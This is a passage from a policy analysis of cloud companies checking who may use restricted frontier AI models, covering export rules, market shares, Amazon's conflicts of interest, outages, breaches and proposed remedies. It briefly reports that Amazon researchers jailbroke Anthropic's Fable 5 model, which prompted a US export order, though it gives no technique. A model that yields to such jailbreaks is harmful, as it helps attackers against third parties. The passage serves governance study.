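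Under the draft, a Chinese developer would need a licence to install a restricted model in a data centre in Frankfurt, but a German company could send prompts to the same model in China without either of them asking the ministry. This keeps the weights under Chinese control and lets developers earn money abroad, but does nothing to stop a foreign criminal from using the model. Preventing misuse is one of the ministry's stated aims, but the draft serves it poorly where the danger comes from the model's answers. Until the ministry finishes the list, exporters of these technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

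The November rule, the Diffusion Rule and the Chinese draft mostly do not restrict ordinary prompts, but the June order against Anthropic does.

European rules put duties on both developers and cloud companies, but none of the main rules requires a cloud company to verify who uses a powerful model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A developer might choose to verify users to reduce those risks.

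The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud companies to manage the risk of attacks on their own systems and to send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. A cloud platform would have to report a break-in in which someone stole Claude's weights, but it normally wouldn't have to report that an ordinary customer had used Claude to plan an attack on somebody else.

The Digital Services Act contains the closest European parallel to a duty to report users. A company that stores information for its customers must tell the authorities if it learns of something that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This duty could apply to a platform that stores prompts and finds a plan to disable a hospital's ventilators. The platform does not have to look for such plans, and it is unclear whether a service that mainly generates answers counts as storing information for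 its customers.

The United Kingdom also regulates cloud companies' security under its Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. Like NIS2, these rules are meant to keep the service running and protect it from attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute is not a regulator and does not decide which customers a cloud company may accept.

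## What can go wrong when a few cloud companies do the checking

If governments had cloud companies check AI users, three American firms would do most of the checking. This would create concentration risk, the harm that can follow when many users depend on a few companies for an essential function. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS took 26% of global spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The next largest, Oracle and Alibaba, had about 4% each (ChannelNews, *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre*, 2026).

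AWS and Microsoft have larger shares in Europe than worldwide. The table compares Synergy's figures with European Commission data from TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* (2026) and with estimates by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

| | World, all cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | Europe, Commission data | UK and European Economic Area, basic computing only, 2024 |
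|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 26% | 30% | 30–40% |
| Microsoft | 19% | 25% | 30–40% |
| Google | 16% | Not given | 5–10% |

None of these figures covers only sales of access to AI models. Customers had even less choice for the most restricted models. They could get Claude Mythos Preview only from Anthropic or these three companies.

The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well. Microsoft and AWS had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for years, and less than 1% of customers switched provider each year. Switching is expensive because providers charge "egress fees" for moving data out, and software and staff skills built for one cloud do not transfer easily to another. A hospital that disliked how AWS checked its staff could leave in principle, but AWS would have little reason to worry that it would.

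Competition authorities have reached different findings on how much AI affects customers' choice of cloud provider. In July 2025, the UK's CMA found that AI played only a limited role, though it expected the role to grow. By June 2026, the European Commission's preliminary view was that AI tools and partnerships had become a "decisive factor" (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). The eleven months between the two findings may explain much of the difference. If the Commission is right, a cloud company that approves users for the best models will also have an advantage in selling them its other services.

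### Amazon as host, investor and informant

Amazon has more ties to the developers whose users it might check than a bank normally has to its customers' suppliers:

- It sells both Claude and OpenAI's models on Bedrock, where the number of tokens processed grew nearly 17-fold in a year, according to Amazon (2026).
- It owns part of Anthropic. The stake was worth about $190 billion at the end of June, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes (2026).
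- It rents computing power to Anthropic, which has committed to buy at least $110 billion worth in the coming years.
- It trains its own Nova models, which compete with Claude.
- It was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, so it could use Mythos Preview when most companies could not.
- Its researchers found the jailbreak that led to the June export order.

Axios asked why Amazon would deal such a blow to a company in which it had invested so much. Amazon's stake is worth about $190 billion, more than two and a half years of AWS's operating profit at the current rate of $17.8 billion a quarter. So Amazon's largest financial interest was in keeping quiet. It had smaller interests in speaking up, since a Bedrock customer who lost Fable 5 could switch to another model on Bedrock and keep paying AWS.

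The government may have approached Amazon first. Politico reported that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, but it is unclear whether Amazon was already testing the model on its own. At least five other companies also called officials, so the government might have issued the order without Amazon's involvement. Amazon said that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. There is no good evidence that Amazon acted to help its own business, but Anthropic's customers, who lost the model, cannot check this because the details are secret.

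A cloud company could also withhold a warning it should give, which is harder to notice. Suppose AWS finds that several approved customers have used Claude in serious attacks, just as Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Reporting this to the government could cut billions from the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic. Outsiders heard about the June warning because it had dramatic effects, but they would probably never find out that Amazon had withheld one.

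Checks would also give cloud companies information about their competitors. An online shop that asked AWS for a less restricted security model might have to tell Amazon, which runs a competing shop, who its owners are and which systems it wants to test. Anthropic now competes in cloud services. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX have entered Synergy's list of the ten largest providers for the first time.

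A company can use one product to disadvantage rivals in another, as the CMA found with Microsoft. Microsoft sells software, such as Windows Server, that customers also run on AWS and Google Cloud. For some of these products, the wholesale price it charged AWS and Google could be higher than the retail price some of its own cloud customers paid. A platform with power over approvals could do something similar by taking a day to process applications for its own models and a month for a rival's.

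Cloud companies can argue that they already hold their customers' most sensitive data and would lose those customers if they abused it. This argument is persuasive about outright spying, which would threaten AWS's whole business. It is less persuasive about small delays and favours, because applicants would struggle to prove them and few customers ever switch providers.

### When the check itself stops working

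On 20 October 2025, an automated system at AWS deleted the address record that other computers used to find an important database in Northern Virginia. Two copies of the system were updating the record at the same time, and one deleted settings that the other had just put into use. AWS repaired the record in under three hours, but the failures had spread to other services and took about 15 hours to clear. Snapchat, Signal and several British banks had problems. For more than an hour, some customers could not sign in to AWS's control panel, including some whose servers were in other regions.

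This matters for user checks because a platform that cannot confirm a user's identity cannot safely give them a restricted model. When Mythos Preview came to Bedrock six months later, AWS ran it only in Northern Virginia. A similar outage would then have cut off every organisation that relied on Bedrock for the model.

Each extra check is also another thing that can break. Suppose the hospital's request needs four services to work: the sign-in system, the register of approved users, the misuse filter and the model. Each is available 99.9% of the time, so each is down for about 9 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If their failures are unrelated, the request succeeds only when all four are working:

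0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.996

(1 − 0.996) × 8,760 ≈ 35 hours

The hospital would lose access to the model for about 35 hours a year instead of 9. If all four depended on the same database and always failed together, the total would be 9 hours, but every customer would lose access at once.

A platform can reduce this downtime by storing each approval for a day. A short failure of the register would then affect only new users, and the expected downtime would fall to about 26 hours. But someone whose approval the government withdrew in the morning might keep using the model until the next day, unless the platform could also send cancellations by another route. With two independent registers, either of which could confirm an approval, both would be down at the same time for only about half a minute a year, but an impostor would need to fool only the one with weaker checks.

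The platform also has to decide whether to let everyone in or keep everyone out if the check is unavailable for longer. For an ordinary model with its safeguards on, letting existing customers in seems reasonable, because keeping the hospital's scheduling program running matters more than a small extra risk of misuse. If the model's hacking safeguards have been removed, the platform should keep everyone out until the check is working again.

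### One key for many doors

In May 2023, hackers whom the US government linked to China began using a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email. Microsoft used the key to mark sign-in passes as genuine, so the hackers could forge their own. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in its software, company and government email systems accepted it too.

The hackers got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. One victim was Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, whose department proposed identity checks for cloud customers the following January. The State Department noticed the intrusion in detailed logs it paid extra for, and told Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the breach. At that point Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained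 the key.

An attacker with a key that could forge logins could pose as an approved user of a restricted model. Identity checks would not stop them, because the real user would already have passed. A thief who copied the register of approvals would learn which organisations could use the most powerful models and which employees to target. A thief who could edit the register could add their own company.

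The review board also found that Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after the process contributed to a large outage. This made the service more reliable but left an old key working for longer. A company that checks users for thousands of hospitals and banks will face the same choice between reliability and security, and a mistake either way will affect all of them.

Large companies probably do ordinary security work better than small ones. Once Microsoft understood the problem, it could block the stolen key for all its customers, whereas hundreds of small providers would each have had to make the repair. But a breach at a small provider would not have exposed two dozen organisations' mail through one key. Platforms can limit the damage from a breach by keeping identity documents out of the register, which needs to record only which accounts are approved, for which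 models and until when.

### Lawful users whom nobody wants to approve

A cloud platform, like the banks that closed money-transfer companies' accounts, has more to lose by admitting a criminal than by rejecting a small consultancy. The problem is worse in cybersecurity because honest and criminal users ask the same questions. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report on Fable 5, told Axios that the researchers had found the flaws by asking what any normal defender would ask.

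Rejected users can try another platform, and they can send prompts to a second cloud without moving their whole business there. How much this helps depends on whether the platforms make the same mistakes. Suppose 100,000 eligible customers apply to all three platforms, and each platform wrongly rejects 2%. If the mistakes are unrelated, all three would reject fewer than one customer on average (0.02³ × 100,000 = 0.8). If all three buy their checks from the same contractor and accept its answer, all three would reject the same 2,000 customers. OpenAI and Anthropic already use the same contractor, Persona.

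Some security researchers have said that they do not understand what kind of access developers have given them, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Independent testers of AI models face a related problem, because developers and governments have not agreed on how much access testers need. A cloud company deciding alone might treat them as ordinary customers who send alarming prompts, although their work is one of the few outside checks on developers.

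### A few phone calls

In December 2010, four companies cut off services to WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret American diplomatic cables, though no court had ordered them to. Amazon stopped hosting the site about a day after a senator's staff had asked the company about it. Amazon said WikiLeaks had broken its terms and denied that it was responding to a government inquiry. Within a week, PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had stopped handling donations to the site.

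The case does not prove that officials caused the decisions, since each company gave its own reasons. But officials can pressure a few large companies much more easily than hundreds, and the user they are targeting may never learn of it. Cloud companies are exposed to this pressure because they sell a great deal to the federal government and need American chips for their foreign data centres. Officials could withdraw the exemption in the November rule that lets these companies send chips to some countries without a licence.

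Developers have already felt this kind of pressure. Anthropic had told officials several times about its plan to release Fable 5 and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company, but the order still came three days after the release. An administration official told Axios that anything as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. Another person familiar with the episode said, "Companies will not screw with the White House." The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) similarly advised businesses that negotiating may bring faster and better results than suing. This may be sound advice for each client, but if every company follows it, courts will rarely rule on what officials may demand.

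Size can also help a company resist government pressure. Microsoft spent more than four years in court fighting an American warrant for emails stored in Ireland, until Congress changed the law in 2018. A small provider could not have afforded that. American courts also offer some protection. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce companies into punishing views the officials dislike. That ruling would be harder to use against an official who cited a secret security concern when asking AWS to drop a customer.

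RUSI argues that a shared standard for access would strengthen companies' position, because a company could point to the rules instead of negotiating alone. The same should apply to cloud platforms. If the law listed the grounds for refusing a user, an official who wanted someone removed would have to cite one of those grounds.

### How allies reacted in June

Foreign customers have the least influence over the list, because they cannot vote for the officials who write it. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that the June order was "not well thought-out" and criticised it for stopping even Canadian and British employees of Anthropic from doing research.

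While the models were offline, European leaders met President Trump, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and other AI executives at a G7 summit in France. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the order itself, and the meeting produced nothing conclusive, only remarks about collaboration and regulation. Governments whose banks and hospitals had just lost access to the models could do little except ask for it to be restored.

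The export order strengthened the case for local alternatives. The European Commission had just announced a "technological sovereignty" package, including a strategy for open-source software and a proposed law to build more computing capacity in Europe. In the United Kingdom, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said they would help design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI doubts that such projects will bring real independence. The shutdown cannot be their original cause, because planning them takes longer than the ten days between Executive Order 14409 and the export order.

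The same caution applies to the Commission's preliminary finding against AWS and Microsoft. The Commission announced it on 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, but it had opened the investigations in November 2025, so the timing alone does not show that the finding was a response.

Some countries may turn instead to open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Many of these models are Chinese. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. A security manager quoted in SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* describes Gulf states working together on a strategy that includes Alibaba and the French company Mistral. If American checks push allies towards open-weight models, companies may be able to check fewer users.

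Cloud companies have tried to reassure Europe. In 2025, Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services there. The promise would not have restored Fable 5, because the Commerce Department sent its order to Anthropic and Microsoft had received no order it could challenge.

### Why a second cloud did not help

Many companies pay for two cloud providers so that one can take over when the other fails. In June this did not help anyone who depended on Fable 5. The order applied to Anthropic, which suspended the model for every user, so the hospital would have lost access to it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

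Which backup works depends on what has failed.

| What goes wrong | Same model on a second cloud | Another American developer's model | Open-weight model on the customer's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cloud has an outage | Works | Works if a different cloud hosts it | Works |
| The US government restricts one developer's model | Does not work | Works | Works |
| The US government restricts all American frontier models abroad | Does not work | Does not work | Works |

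The option in the last column is the most expensive, since the hospital would have to buy chips and hire people to run them. It would also have to accept a weaker model. A second American developer is the more realistic backup for most businesses, but it has limits too. In June, when Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks, OpenAI was offering its newest model to only about 20 partners, at the government's request. Customers could still switch to an older model.

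Some businesses did not know that they needed to switch. Mayur Upadhyaya, who runs the monitoring company APIContext, told SC Magazine UK that he and a manager at a large cloud provider had discussed businesses whose automated systems were set to use the newest Claude model. When the model became unavailable, those systems stopped working without any warning to staff. The account is secondhand and includes no numbers, but such failures are plausible. A business can easily test for them by switching off its main model for an hour at a quiet time and seeing what breaks.

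### The case for a few large checkers

Supervisors can examine three companies far more thoroughly than several hundred. When the Commerce Department proposed identity checks in 2024, it could not tell whether 25 or 1,837 resellers would be affected. An agency with ten inspectors could keep three of them permanently at each of the three largest platforms. If it had to supervise 1,837 companies, each inspector would be responsible for about 184 and could spend little more than one working day a year on each company.

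Large platforms also spread fixed costs over more customers. The CMA found that the biggest cloud companies have lower average costs than small ones. It was describing cloud services in general, but fraud investigators, secure storage and round-the-clock staff probably also cost less per customer on a large platform. A platform with more traffic can also recognise an unusual request more easily, because it has more ordinary requests to compare against.

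European financial supervisors have accepted this reasoning to some extent. In November 2025, they named AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft among 19 technology suppliers they would oversee directly, because so many banks and insurers rely on them. This leaves the concentration in place but gives supervisors the power to inspect the suppliers.

Rules on checking users may be hard to enforce against the largest cloud companies. A regulator's strongest penalty for careless checks would be to stop a platform from offering restricted models, which would cut off every approved hospital and power company that used it. A regulator may therefore hesitate to impose that penalty on AWS, even if it would readily impose it on a small company. The US government kept buying from Microsoft after the review board's harsh report. Fines and orders to fix the checks would be more credible threats, provided the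 fines were large enough to matter to companies that make billions of dollars a quarter.

Letting a few cloud companies monitor use is therefore easier to defend than letting them decide who qualifies for access, because monitoring has to happen where the requests arrive. Different organisations can do the two jobs.

### Remedies

**Separate verifiers.** If an independent organisation decided who qualified, Amazon would no longer judge the customers of companies it invests in or competes with. The online shop could explain its ownership and security plans to someone who does not run a rival shop. But AWS would still see the requests and could still misuse what it learned from them. The verifier would also be another service that can fail or lose data. If every platform hired the same verifier, checking would still be concentrated in one company, and that company would have less money to spend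 on security than Amazon.

A credential that works on every cloud platform would spare customers such as hospitals repeated checks. It would also make switching providers easier, though customers would still face fees for moving their data out and have staff trained on their current platform. But if a credential were wrongly withdrawn, the withdrawal would apply on every platform at once. At least two organisations should issue credentials, and both should have to meet the same minimum standard so that criminals do not all apply to the more lenient one.

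Europe is closest to imposing duties not to discriminate on cloud providers. If the European Commission confirms its view that AWS and Microsoft are "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, they will have six months to comply with rules on working with rivals' products, locking in customers and favouring their own services, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* (2026). Officials had aimed for a decision in November, and by December TechRadar was reporting that one was expected within weeks.

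Britain has relied more on persuasion. The CMA's investigators recommended that the regulator consider giving AWS and Microsoft a special status that would let it impose binding rules on them. In March 2026, its board accepted voluntary steps instead (Kirkwood, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, 2026). *Actions on cloud and business software* (CMA, 2026) lists the companies' promises, which include waiving egress fees for at least 180 days when a customer leaves and building direct connections between their clouds. The board admitted that the effect on customers' choice "remains to be seen". The CMA is investigating Microsoft's business software separately, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

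These measures would make it easier to leave a platform or combine two, but none clearly covers the approval of users. A rule on approvals could require each platform to apply the same criteria to its own models and its rivals', and to publish how long approvals take and how many applicants it refuses, broken down by developer. A regulator could then see an unexplained gap of several weeks between approval times for the platform's own models and its rivals', even if no single applicant could prove unfair treatment.

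An appeals service for AI access would help a consultancy that a cloud platform had rejected out of caution. It could resemble Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which hears small businesses' complaints about their banks for free and can order the banks to pay compensation. The AI service would need security-cleared staff, since some refusals would be based on secret information, and would have to decide cases within days rather than months. Its cost looks modest compared with the cost of checking every user, and its decisions would also show which platform made the most mistakes.

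Since April 2026, British banks have had to give most new customers 90 days' notice and specific reasons before closing an account, with exceptions for cases such as suspected serious crime. A cloud platform could give similar notice before changing its criteria or ending service to a type of business. It would need a similar exception for suspected attackers.

Notice from the platform would not have helped in June, because the government demanded immediate action and the platforms learned of the demand no earlier than Anthropic did. Only a law binding officials could have made a difference. Anthropic has called for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers and give users certainty about access. A law binding officials could let them suspend the dangerous use at once but require them to give reasons and advance notice before cutting off everything else. However, a severe jailbreak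 makes it impossible to block only the dangerous use, so a time limit on total shutdowns would work better than a ban on them. Officials could order a total shutdown immediately, but it would lapse after a few days unless an independent reviewer who had seen the evidence agreed to extend it.
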